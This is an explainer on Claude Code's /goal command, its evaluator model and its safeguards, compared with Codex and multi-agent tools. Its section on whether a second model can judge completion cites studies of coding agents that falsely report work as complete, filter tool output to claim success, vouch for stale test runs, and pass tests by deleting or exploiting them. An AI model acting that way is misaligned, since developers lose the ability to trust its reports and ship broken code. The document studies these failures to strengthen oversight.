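A Stop hook runs whenever Claude finishes a response, even if Claude doesn't believe the task is complete. If Claude ends its turn by asking for a password that only the developer knows, the evaluator may return "not yet met" because tests are failing. Claude then receives an instruction to continue instead of the password, and can either ask again or guess.

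If Claude answers the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool, such as reading a file or running a command, Claude Code ends the loop with a warning. This can happen when Claude keeps asking questions. The developer gets control back, the goal stays set, and evaluation resumes after the next prompt. According to the hooks guide, the default limit for Stop hooks is eight refusals in a row, and developers can raise it.

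The safeguard stops only loops in which Claude uses no tools. If Claude runs the same failing test after every refusal, each run counts as tool use and resets the count. This loop ends only if the evaluator judges the condition unachievable, the condition contains a limit, the session hits an error, or the developer steps in. A limit on turns is therefore worth including even in a condition that seems easy to meet.

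The "impossible" verdict is for conditions that can never hold. For instance, the condition might require the login tests to pass and forbid changing the test files, but one of the tests contains a wrong expected value. Claude can show that the two requirements contradict each other, and the evaluator can then end the goal instead of sending Claude back to try again. The developer can read the reason in the transcript's failed entry and relax the constraint.

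A developer can also interrupt Claude in the middle of a turn. Stop hooks do not run after an interruption, so the evaluator does not immediately make Claude continue.

### Errors that clear, retry or pause a goal

A turn can also end because a request to the model fails. In that case Claude Code does not run the Stop hook, so no verdict arrives to start the next turn. What happens to the goal depends on the error:

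| Error | What happens to the goal |
| :--- | :--- |
| Failed login to the Claude account, no credit left, model not available, or a conversation too long even after compaction | Claude Code clears it and names the cause |
| Overloaded server or dropped connection | It stays set, and Claude Code retries up to three times before pausing it |
| Rate limit, usage limit, or another hook that ended the turn | It stays set but pauses |

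Whether the goal stays active after an error depends on whether retrying could help. A dropped connection often recovers within minutes. A retry during a rate limit would hit the same limit, and an account without credit won't work until someone adds more. After an error that retrying can't fix, the developer fixes the cause and types the goal again. Login failures are an exception in the desktop app and in cloud sessions. The app or service manages the login there and can restore it, so the goal stays active.

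A paused goal resumes when the developer sends any message. If the session is set to continue when a usage limit resets, Claude resumes the goal at the reset without a message.

The retries and the notices that explain a pause were added in September and exist only in interactive sessions. Before that, Claude Code left the goal active after a server overload or a rate limit, and the documentation described no automatic retry. A developer could return to a session that showed an active goal even though Claude had not worked on it for hours.

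### Waiting for background work

Claude can start a long command in the background and end its turn while the command runs. If the website's complete test suite takes 40 minutes, Claude might start it, write that it is waiting for the result, and stop. If the evaluator ran at that point, it would return "not yet met" because the result isn't in the conversation yet, and Claude would be sent back to work with nothing to do.

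Claude Code skips the evaluation whenever a background command, such as a test suite, or a subagent is still running at the end of a turn. When the test suite finishes, Claude Code delivers the output to Claude as a new turn. Claude Code evaluates the goal at the end of the next turn that leaves nothing running.

A background command can also hang and never return a result. To catch this, Claude Code sends Claude periodic check-ins. Each one lists the running tasks, with instructions to read their output, keep waiting for those that are making progress, and fix or stop those that are stuck. By default, check-ins are due 30 minutes, 1.5 hours and 3.5 hours after the wait begins, then every two hours.

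When an interactive session sits idle, Claude Code starts a turn on its own to deliver a check-in, at most three times before the developer sends another prompt. If the test suite hangs at 6 p.m. after the developer has gone home, the check-ins arrive at 6:30, 7:30 and 9:30. If Claude mistakes the hung suite for a slow one each time, nothing more happens until the developer sends another prompt the next morning.

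In sessions started with `-p`, Claude Code delivers check-ins only at the end of a turn, so none arrive while Claude is waiting for a hung command.

Claude might start a local web server in the background to test the login page in a browser, then leave it running. Anthropic's documentation makes no exception for commands that are meant to run indefinitely, so the server could postpone the evaluation for as long as it runs, even after all the tests have passed. The developer can avoid this by adding "stop the local server before finishing" to the condition.

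The `CLAUDE_CODE_GOAL_CHECKIN_MINUTES` setting changes the first interval, and the later ones scale with it. A value of 10 would put the first three check-ins at 10, 30 and 70 minutes. A value of 0 turns off both the check-ins and the automatic retries after errors, so a long interval is better for someone who wants fewer check-ins but still wants the retries.

### What Anthropic added after launch

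The command Anthropic released in May had the basic loop but few of these safeguards. The dates come from Anthropic's release notes and documentation, which give no exact date for several August versions. Anthropic had reached version 2.1.251 by August 29.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 2.1.139 | May 11 | `/goal` appears and clears when the condition is met |
| 2.1.143 | May 15 | Evaluation waits for background work, and Stop hooks get a limit of eight refusals in a row |
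| 2.1.227 | August 10 | Claude can propose a goal |
| 2.1.234 | August | Check-ins during long background work |
| 2.1.236 | August | Check-ins can start a turn in an idle session |
| 2.1.239 | August | All check-ins become less frequent over time, and goals survive every way of resuming a session |
| 2.1.246 | August | At most three idle check-ins between prompts |
| 2.1.269 | September | Automatic retries, and notices that explain a pause |

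The May 15 fixes were the most urgent. The release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.143* describe Stop hooks that could keep Claude from ever stopping. Since `/goal` is a Stop hook, a goal could presumably have gotten stuck the same way during the command's first four days. The notes also list a fix for an evaluator that ran too early, which claudekit, a site that summarizes Claude Code updates, attributes to background commands and subagents.

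The notes describe a limit of eight consecutive refusals, with no exception for tool use. Taken literally, that limit would have stopped a large migration at the eighth refusal even if Claude was making steady progress. Under the current guide, only refusals with no tool use in between count toward the limit, which suits long jobs much better.

Since the August 10 change, Claude can propose a goal, so users don't have to type `/goal` to start one. According to Tech Dev Notes, Claude can also set a goal without proposing it first if the user has already stated the outcome. Users can turn the proposals off with a setting.

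Anthropic probably added the third verdict, "impossible", between mid-June and September. In its digest for the launch week, Anthropic mentioned only that a goal clears once the condition is met. On June 18, 葉 still described the evaluator's answer as yes or no, with the loop running until the condition held or the user stopped it. The "impossible" verdict appears in an edition of Anthropic's documentation that covers the August limit on idle check-ins but not the September retries. The verdict could be older, though, because the June article may have left out a rare outcome.

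## Can a second model tell when the work is done?

With `/goal`, Anthropic takes the decision that the work is complete away from the model doing the work and gives it to a fresh one. The case for this rests on three claims:

1. An agent is a poor judge of whether its own work is finished.
2. A fresh model is a better judge.
3. The transcript contains the evidence that the fresh model needs.

If all three hold, the evaluator's verdict is more reliable than Claude's own decision to stop.

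`/goal` can be useful even if this conclusion is too strong. The evaluator runs only after Claude stops, so it can only accept the stop or refuse it. If it misses half of the cases where work is unfinished, it still sends Claude back to work in the other half. The conclusion matters to a developer who wants to merge the code without reviewing it when the evaluator returns "met".

### Agents often report unfinished work as complete

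*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 programming tasks. Each task was a chain of 5 to 15 large requests, such as moving an interpreter from one version of the Lua language to the next. Every request had a time limit of two to four hours, and tests mostly hidden from the agent determined whether it succeeded. The researchers classified a sample of 2,157 final reports. In 52% of the failed requests, the agent reported the work as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing feature. In another 26%, it named specific gaps but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. Few of the failed requests came close to the time limit.

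Agents that named a gap in their work and stopped are the easiest cases for `/goal`, because they reported the gap themselves. Such cases are also common among Claude's failures. Claude Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed requests and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model exceeded 37%.

A clean report is also more informative from some models than from others. When Opus 5.5 reported completion without reservations, the tests failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% across all its requests. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so a clean report barely lowered the chance of failure.

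Agents also misreport simpler things, such as whether they have read every file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fit easily into their context windows. A file counted as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by this lenient measure, 67.9% of 1,140 runs missed at least one file. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

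The same problem occurs in real sessions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from recorded developer sessions against the record of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, includes a typical exchange. A developer asked for an item-by-item check of a task, and the agent answered that all ten items were in place. In the next message, the developer reported an error because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

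An agent can also mislead by leaving things out. In 27.5% of the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, the agent neither claimed to have read everything nor disclosed the gap. For Grok-4.6 the share was 65.9%. In *AgentSWE* (2026), an experiment in which coding agents built and improved other agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's final report left out four results that had gotten worse, although the agent had recorded them for the version it delivered.

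Agents can also err by continuing after the work is done. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue et al., 2026) studied about 6,000 runs of eight open models on real bug reports. When the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, first saw its own tests pass, the researchers asked whether it would submit the fix now. It agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although most of the fixes it kept working on already passed the hidden tests. This also makes the agent a poor judge of completion, but `/goal` can't help because its evaluator has no way to interrupt Claude while it keeps revising finished work.

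Admissions of failure deserve more trust than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. An evaluator can therefore accept "the lint step still fails" without proof, but should ask for evidence of "everything passes".

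### A fresh model helps, but `/goal` is only partly fresh

The best evidence for a separate judge comes from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They asked models to write code fixes and rate their correctness, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the fix appeared as text supplied by a user.

The researchers used a score called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good fixes from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its fix one turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it did both in the same response. The models mostly overrated their incorrect fixes. This bias arose when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own output. Just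 telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias, and more reasoning did not remove it.

The `/goal` evaluator avoids part of this problem because a different model wrote the code. But it reads the same conversation as Claude, including Claude's explanations and closing message. The fresh judge in the experiment saw only the problem and the fix.

An agent's closing message can sway a model that judges its work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five models as judges of customer-service conversations in which the agent had either completed a task or falsely claimed to. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. Three of the models rated conversations with confident closing language as considerably more complete, whether or not the agent had completed the task. The best result, 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, came after Advani removed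 the closing message. Giving that model the full task specification did not produce a higher score.

Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are well behind current models. Yang, He and colleagues used the much newer GPT-6 Astra to look for false claims in real work reports. With a one-sentence request, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were false. With a list of the ways reports go wrong, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. A `/goal` user can supply some of this guidance by naming the required evidence in the condition. However, the guided judge could also compare each claim with the record, one at a time, while `/goal` produces a single verdict on the whole condition.

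The default evaluator is a small Haiku model, so results for small judges are relevant too. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted single faults in recordings of a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter model told to check every step caught every fault of the four kinds that left the agent's final reply unchanged, and it raised no false alarms on 100 clean recordings. It could not detect these faults when it saw only the request and the reply. This supports giving the evaluator the whole conversation instead of a summary.

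The step-checking judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge always caught one of them, but it caught the other three only once in 42 attempts. A model with 8 billion parameters flagged every clean recording, which made it useless as a judge. Neither judge is a Haiku model, and the `/goal` documentation gives no error rate for the evaluator.

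Yang, Xue and colleagues tested a decision close to the one `/goal` makes. They gave a fresh copy of the working model the bug report, the current fix, and the command and output of a passing test, and asked it to judge whether to submit. This judge marked 160 of 272 fixes as needing more work when they already passed the hidden tests. It recognized finished work more often than the working agent had, but a simple rule did better than either. Stopping once the same fix had passed its tests twice cut the cost by 20.8%, compared with 14.0% for the judge, with the same small loss in solved tasks.

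Judges of web-browsing agents were similarly cautious. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language models judged 292 attempts that experts had labeled. They recognized only 35–65% of the successful attempts, but when they declared success, they were right 77–89% of the time. That second rate is high enough for deciding whether an agent should try again, but too low for merging code without a review.

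A separate judge is therefore a reasonable choice, especially when it is a capable model with specific instructions, but it is still a fallback for work that a program can't check. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a guide to building agent loops, ranks checks by rigor on five levels, with exit codes and exact comparisons at the top and a model's opinion on the fourth level. If a loop needs a model's opinion, the guide recommends using a different model from the one that did the work.

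### Outcomes gives the grader its own context

Anthropic built a more independent judge into Outcomes, the Managed Agents feature that Willison saw launched as a public beta at the May conference. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria such as "the CSV contains a price column with numeric values". A grader scores the finished file against each criterion and returns an explanation, and the agent revises the file. The cycle runs up to three times by default, and the developer can allow up to 20.

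The grader works in a separate context window, so the agent's reasoning can't influence it. It can look for evidence itself. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent writes a brief on electric-vehicle charging with quotations from its sources. The grader opens every cited web page, searches for the quotation and checks that it supports the claim. A `/goal` evaluator could make these checks only if Claude had already printed the relevant passages in the conversation.

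According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), Outcomes raised the task success rate in internal tests by up to 10 percentage points over "a standard prompting loop", with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Anthropic also reported gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files in the same tests.

"Up to 10 points" is a best case, and Anthropic did not publish the average gain, the number of tasks or the starting success rate. The starting rate matters because a rise from 40% to 50% removes one in six failures, while a rise from 85% to 95% removes two in three.

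The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of the grader. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent in the comparison had the same rubric or the same number of attempts, and a difference in either could account for part of the gain. It also doesn't say how often the grader approved bad work, which a developer needs to know before trusting its approval. The result is not an estimate of what `/goal` achieves, because this grader inspects the finished file in its own context.

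### A transcript shows what Claude did better than whether it worked

A transcript is good evidence of what an agent did. Smyth and colleagues used the transcript alone to establish which files an agent had opened. A transcript can also contain signs of a defect that the agent dismissed. In one run that Zeng and colleagues describe, a type checker (a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data) flagged 11 methods, and Claude Fable 5.1 judged the warnings acceptable. An evaluator with the condition "the type checker reports no errors" would have had enough evidence to conclude that the work wasn't done.

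It is harder to establish whether the code is correct, because the transcript contains only the checks that the agent chose to run. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that work through a command line. The agents almost always checked a complete solution, but their checks caught only 61% of the incorrect ones. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it found none, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. An evaluator that accepts a clean check as proof can therefore approve incorrect code, even if it reads the transcript carefully.

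Running the right tests helps, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a fix is correct. Yang, Xue and colleagues found that 28% of fixes failed the hidden tests even when the agent's tests had passed and came from the same file or module as the hidden ones. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, an agent built a program that lays out web pages. The program passed every public test but incorrectly sized floating elements, which text flows around. Only two public tests covered these elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

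Claude can also shorten the evidence before it reaches the conversation. In one session studied by Yang, He and colleagues, an agent filtered a lint tool's output to keep only lines containing "Checked", and then reported "All clean." The remaining line showed that the tool had run, but not that it had found no errors. Asking for an exit code doesn't always solve this. When one command passes its output to another, the shell normally returns the exit code of the last command, so a 0 may come from the filter instead of the lint tool.

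Sometimes a program passes tests by exploiting them. Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own tests to find such weaknesses. A planted file made a Java test runner report every test as passed. A function that stored its earlier answers appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the legitimate reference solution. Another attack used a configuration setting to hide warnings about outdated code and left the code in place. The researchers devised these attacks themselves, so they show what is possible, not how often agents do it. In a transcript, the test output would look like a genuine success, so the evaluator would have to notice the earlier edit that made it possible.

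*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) measured a related problem in customer service, where an agent can reach the right result while breaking the company's rules. GPT-5 succeeded on 79% of retail tasks by the usual measure, but on only 58% when the procedure also counted. For a Mistral model, the rate fell from 68% to 16%. A language model found the violations, and human reviewers agreed with 89% of the 150 judgments they checked. A broken rule isn't necessarily an attempt to cheat, but if a completion condition names only the final state, an agent can likewise meet it by any route, including one the developer would have forbidden.

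### Five hard cases for the evaluator

The website's 14 login tests can show where the evaluator is likely to go wrong. The table's entries are inferred from how `/goal` works and are not test results.

| Case | Would a constraint catch it? | Would a script catch it? | Would human review catch it? |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude deletes three failing tests | Usually, if it forbids changes to the tests | Only if it also checks that all 14 tests ran | Yes, the pull request shows the deletion |
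| The tests ran before the last edit | Usually, if it requires a later run | Yes, by running them again | Only if the reviewer reruns them |
| Claude writes "all tests pass" without running them | Usually, if it requires the output | Yes | Only if the reviewer looks for the output or runs them |
| A flaky test happens to pass | Partly, if it requires repeated runs | Partly, if it repeats the test | Sometimes, if the reviewer knows the test |
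| The condition can never hold | No, though a turn limit should end the loop | No, it fails without showing why | Yes, if Claude explains the conflict |

After a test is deleted, the remaining 11 tests pass, so "all tests in test/auth pass" is literally true. Even a careful evaluator could return "met", because the fault is in the condition. A script that only runs the tests would accept the result for the same reason. Zeng and colleagues prevented this in their own tests by giving no credit when a group runs fewer tests than it should.

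**Stale output.** The evaluator has to match each result to the version of the code that produced it. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. In one session studied by Yang, He and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the website was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was for an older version. Compaction could make such mistakes harder to spot if the summary keeps the result but drops the order of events.

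A false statement of success should be the easiest case for the evaluator, because the conversation contains no test output. The evaluator can detect that the test command is missing, which a person who reads only Claude's final report can't do. If Claude falsely claims to have read files instead, a script could search the transcript for one distinctive line from each file, much as Smyth and colleagues did.

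Repeated attempts make a flaky test more likely to pass by luck. If broken code passes a test in one run out of five, a loop that reruns the test until it passes has about a 67% chance of a false pass within five runs. Requiring 20 passes in a row is much stricter, but a test that fails in one run out of ten would still meet that requirement about 12% of the time. These rates are hypothetical and assume that the runs are independent.

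When a test expects the wrong value and the condition forbids changing the test, the second model can judge the goal impossible only if Claude shows the conflict, which Claude may not do. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments with broken tools and missing files in which agents hid the problem and reported success. Claude could also write code that returns the wrong value just for this test. The condition would then be met and the goal marked as achieved, but the login code would have a new bug. A developer who reads the change could correct the test instead.

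### Small error rates add up over many turns

The evaluator gives a verdict every time Claude stops, so a long job gives it many chances to be wrong. Suppose it returns "met" on 2% of unfinished turns and that each error is independent of the others. Over 20 unfinished turns, the chance of no false "met" is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the job has about a 33% chance of stopping early.

The same calculation for other hypothetical rates gives these chances of stopping early:

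| False "met" per unfinished turn | 5 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

To keep the risk below 5% over 20 turns, the evaluator could make at most one such error in about 390 verdicts.

Even with a 33% risk of stopping early, using the evaluator is an improvement on Claude working alone. Without `/goal` or a person typing "keep going", the same job would end at the first of its 20 unfinished turns. With the evaluator, it gets through all 20 about two times in three, but the developer can't treat "met" as proof that the work is done.

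Claude and the evaluator are unlikely to make independent errors because they read the same conversation, so a misleading test result can lead both to the same wrong conclusion. Using two separate copies of one model doesn't solve this, as *NavHarness* (2026) notes about a robot navigation system in which a model checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

Some conditions are also much riskier than others. Imagine ten jobs of 20 turns each. Nine have precise conditions that the evaluator never misjudges, and one has a vague condition that it wrongly accepts on 20% of turns. The average error rate is again 2%, but only about 10% of jobs stop early, instead of 33%, because the job with the vague condition has a 99% chance of stopping early and the others have none. Rewriting that one condition would prevent more early stops than using a slightly better evaluator for all ten jobs.

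The evaluator can also make the opposite error and reject finished work. If it did so as often as the judge tested by Yang, Xue and colleagues, about 59% of the time, Claude would take 1.4 unnecessary turns on average, again assuming independent errors. Claude could also change the code during these turns. In the same experiments, one model's later edits broke correct fixes more often than they repaired incorrect ones, while another's mostly helped.

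A scripted Stop hook that runs the login tests would limit the damage from a false "met". The goal would clear, but the hook would still block Claude from stopping while a test was failing. The evaluator's errors would then matter only for the parts of the condition that the hook doesn't check.

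## How the two features differ from similar tools

Before Anthropic released either feature, developers could already keep an agent working past the end of a turn and run several agents at once. Tools that keep an agent working, such as `/goal`, differ mainly in what starts the next turn. Tools for running several agents, such as agent view, differ in who divides the work.

### The Ralph loop

The simplest way to start another turn is a shell loop. According to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*, the developer Geoffrey Huntley shared a deliberately crude version in July 2025 that runs a coding agent on a prompt and reruns it on the same prompt each time it finishes. Developers call this the Ralph loop, after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but cheerful child in *The Simpsons*. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) writes that he began experimenting with the technique in about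 June 2025 and that it went viral in the last weeks of that year.

Repeating a prompt is useful because the files change between runs. The prompt might tell the agent to take the next unfinished item from a task list, do it, run the tests and tick it off. In *The Ralph Playbook*, Farr keeps the task list, the specifications and the working instructions in separate files, because each run starts with an empty context window and only the files carry over. The fortieth item therefore gets as much room in the context window as the first, but the agent loses anything it learned and did not write down.

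Huntley's loop runs until someone stops it. Anthropic turned the technique into a Claude Code plugin in late 2025. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* describes a Stop hook that catches Claude as it tries to exit and feeds it the prompt again. The developer can set a maximum number of iterations and a "completion promise", a word such as "DONE". The loop ends when Claude prints that word or reaches the maximum.

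`/goal` resembles this plugin more than the original loop, since both use a Stop hook and stay in one session. Claude ends the plugin's loop by printing a word, whereas the evaluator decides when `/goal` ends. If the evaluator refuses to end the work, Claude receives the evaluator's reason instead of the repeated prompt. The plugin is better at enforcing a limit, because a program applies it rather than a model.

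Unlike `/goal`, Claude Code's `/loop` command waits for a time interval before starting the next turn. It repeats a prompt until the developer stops it or Claude decides that the work is done, which suits a job like checking a deployment every five minutes. A routine starts a session in the cloud on a schedule, so it doesn't need an open session. A scripted Stop hook, like `/goal`, acts as soon as Claude stops, but a program decides whether Claude continues.

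### Codex had /goal first

OpenAI added `/goal` to the terminal version of Codex, its coding agent, eleven days before Anthropic released its own command. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described OpenAI's feature on April 30 as the company's "own version of the Ralph loop". It was still experimental and had to be switched on by users on May 14, when *Codex /goal vs Claude Code /goal* (2026) compared the two companies' documentation. gihyo.jp (2026) reported that OpenAI made it generally available on May 21 in the Codex app, its code-editor extension and the terminal. Anthropic's command was therefore the first of the two to be available without an experimental label.

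The most important difference between the two commands is what checks whether the goal has been met. Codex has no separate evaluator. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that Codex itself uses the text of the goal to decide what to do next and whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition".

OpenAI's guide to goals, as summarized in gu-log's *OpenAI's Codex Goals Guide* (2026), requires a check against concrete evidence such as test results, logs or benchmark output. But the same model writes the code and checks it, which Vaughan (2026), in *The Autonomous Execution Convergence*, considers the design's main weakness. Experiments by Khullar and colleagues support that concern, since models rated their own fixes less accurately in the conversation where they had written them.

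Unlike Claude Code's evaluator, Codex's judge has the advantage of being able to open a file or rerun a test before it decides. But a single false "done" ends a Codex run, while a Claude Code run ends this way only if the working model stops too early and the evaluator accepts it.

Codex has stronger budget controls. *Codex /goal Implementation*, a description of the source code, lists an optional token budget and counters that record tokens and time for each goal. Vaughan's sample configuration sets the budget at 500,000 tokens. Shi, who also studied the code, says that Codex instructs the model near the limit to start no substantial new work and to summarize what it tried, what it found and what should happen next.

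When the budget runs out, Codex marks the goal as budget-limited instead of achieved. In Shi's example, this happens after the delay at a shop's checkout has fallen from 180 milliseconds to 130. Claude Code has no such budget, and if the user writes a limit into the condition, Claude Code may record an unfinished goal as achieved. Codex has the better design for a developer who mainly worries about a large overnight bill.

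The two commands also handle interruptions differently. Codex has `/goal pause` and `/goal resume`, and interrupting a run pauses its goal. According to *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), since version 0.133.0 a paused goal stays paused when the developer reopens the session. Earlier versions reactivated it, which could restart an expensive job by accident.

Claude Code's documentation lists no command for pausing a goal. Anthropic defines `/goal stop` as another name for `/goal clear`, so it removes the goal. An active goal survives reopening the session, so a developer who returns to a migration session the next day to ask one small question can set the whole migration running again unless they clear the goal first.

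Codex also does not start another turn automatically if the model continues toward a goal without using any tool, according to gu-log. Claude Code allows several such turns before it ends the loop. Codex's rule returns control to the user sooner when the model is only asking a question.

Both commands limit the goal to 4,000 characters. For longer instructions, OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* suggests putting the details in a file and referring to it in the goal. This is riskier in Claude Code because the evaluator can't open the file.

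### Is Anthropic's command a direct port?

jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarizes video tutorials, calls Claude Code's `/goal` "a direct port" of the Codex command with the "same semantics". A post by a training company, Data Science Dojo's */goal Is Becoming the Default Pattern for AI Agents*, makes the opposite claim, that the two companies arrived at the design independently. Neither offers evidence about how Anthropic developed the command.

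The two companies' documentation shows differences in judging, budgets and pausing, so it doesn't support the claim that the two commands have the "same semantics". The wiki itself describes Claude Code's arrangement as a "worker" and a "boss", and Codex has no boss in that sense. Anthropic built its command on the Stop hook, which it had used for its Ralph plugin months earlier, so there is no reason to think it carried over OpenAI's implementation.

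It is also hard to believe that Anthropic designed its command entirely independently. The name, the way to display the current goal, the `clear` command and the character limit all match, and OpenAI's version had already been public for eleven days. On May 4, a user had asked in Claude Code's GitHub repository for parity with the Codex command. Anthropic most likely adopted OpenAI's name and interface but used its own mechanism, perhaps one it was already building. Anthropic's page on the command doesn't mention Codex, so the dates and the resemblance are the only evidence. By late June, Grok Build also had a `/goal` command, which Vaughan included in a comparison.

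### Who divides the work

Running several agents raises a different problem, because someone has to decide which agent does what and pass on anything that the others need to know. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* sorts Claude Code's own options partly by who coordinates and whether the workers communicate. Terminal tabs and the newer Projects fit the same scheme:

| Tool | Who assigns the work | Do the workers communicate? |
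| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Terminal tabs or tmux | The developer | Only if someone has one session message another |
| Agent view | The developer | Only if someone has one session message another |
| Subagents | Claude, within one session | They report to that session, and those with names can message each other |
| Agent teams | A lead session, though teammates can also pick their own tasks | Yes, directly |
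| Dynamic workflows | A script | The script runs the workers and has their results checked against each other |
| Projects | A coordinating Claude | They share a memory |

The first two rows are the same, and agent view adds no coordination beyond what tabs provide. Its background sessions also have a precedent in tmux, where a program keeps running after the terminal window closes and the developer can reconnect to it later. But tmux handles Claude Code like any other program, so it can't sort sessions by whether they are waiting for an answer.

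Subagents are for side tasks whose details the developer won't need again. If Claude has to search thousands of log lines for one error, a subagent can read them in its own context window and return a short summary. The main conversation stays small, and the developer deals with only one session.

In an agent team, each worker is a full Claude Code session. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a shared task list from which teammates claim the next free task. They can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. Anthropic recommends teams for debugging with competing theories, where each teammate tests one explanation and challenges the others.

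When a teammate submits a plan for approval, Claude Code approves it immediately, without the team lead reviewing it. Developers who want a check can write a hook that blocks a task from being marked complete. Teams are still experimental and off by default, and Anthropic warns that they use significantly more tokens than a single session.

A dynamic workflow moves the plan out of the conversation and into a script. The script determines which subagents run and in which order, so Claude doesn't have to keep track of the plan from turn to turn during a long job. Anthropic recommends workflows for jobs that need more than a handful of subagents, such as a 500-file migration.

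Projects do something similar in the cloud. In the September 17 version, described in Anthropic's *Projects redesigned* (2026), a coordinating Claude splits a request into threads, reviews the results and assembles them. Each thread is a cloud session with its own branch and copy of the repository. The developer can talk to the coordinator or open a single thread. Anthropic first offered this version in beta to some Pro and Max subscribers and put others on a waitlist.

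### Other screens for the same job

OpenAI's Codex app is the closest counterpart to agent view from another large AI company. A Codex thread is equivalent to a session, and a developer can run several at once, locally or in the cloud. While a goal is active, the app shows its progress above the input box, with buttons to pause, resume, edit or clear it, which gives the developer more control over one job than a row in agent view does. Agent view is more useful for deciding which of ten jobs to look at, because it groups them by what the developer needs to do.

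In Codex's terminal version, the `/agent` command lets a developer switch between threads, including those of subagents, and continue the work there. Agent view has no rows for subagents, so the developer must reach them through the session that started them. OpenAI advises against letting two threads change the same files. A cloud thread avoids this problem by working on its own clone of the repository, much as a session in agent view moves to its own worktree.

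Anthropic's Projects screen has the project chat in the middle and a list of threads beside it, so it looks like agent view with a conversation added. In agent view, each session's questions and results go to the developer, whereas in a project most of them can go to the coordinator. This is convenient as long as the coordinator notices the problems the developer would have noticed.

Coding tools had lists of agents before the spring of 2026. GitHub announced a "mission control" for assigning and tracking coding agents in October 2025, Cursor rebuilt its editor around parallel agents the same month, and Google released its Antigravity editor with a manager screen in November. Claude Squad, an open-source terminal program from 2025, also combined a list of agents with tmux sessions and worktrees.

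### Migrating 40 modules

Suppose the website has grown to 40 modules that all use an old payment interface, and the developer has to move them to a new one. One session with `/goal` could do the whole job, one module at a time. The condition might require that a search for the old interface's name finds nothing and that the full test suite passes after the last edit. A script can run both checks, so a scripted Stop hook would be stricter and hardly more work. A Ralph loop would fit if the conversation grew too long, since each module would get a fresh context window. `/loop` would be a poor choice because there is nothing to wait for between modules.

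The condition should cover only the migration. In *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes giving Codex goals that combined finding bugs with reaching high test coverage. The agent did far better at one than the other. A developer who also wants better tests for the 40 modules should set that as a separate goal in another session.

Working in parallel saves time if the modules are independent, with their own files and tests. At 15 minutes per module, one session would need ten hours for 40 modules, while twenty agents with two modules each would need half an hour. The saving is smaller when somebody has to review the result, because at ten minutes per module the review takes almost seven hours either way.

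The `/batch` command suits the parallel version better than agent view, although Anthropic recommends agent view for independent tasks. In agent view, the developer would have to dispatch 40 nearly identical tasks and then watch 40 rows. With `/batch`, Claude splits the work among 5 to 30 subagents that each work in a worktree and open a pull request, so some subagents would get more than one of the 40 modules. If the developer also wants the agents to check each other's modules, a dynamic workflow is the better choice.

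Agent view becomes useful for the exceptions. If 37 modules migrate cleanly and three fail for different reasons, each failure may need a separate decision from the developer. Three separate sessions work well here because the developer can answer the questions that come up in each one separately.

Now suppose the modules share an adapter, a piece of code that translates between the website and the payment interface, and it has to change too. Forty sessions in separate worktrees would each start with the old adapter and might rewrite it differently. The developer should first use a single session to make the adapter support both interfaces, and merge that change. The 40 modules are then independent again, so the parallel tools work as before.

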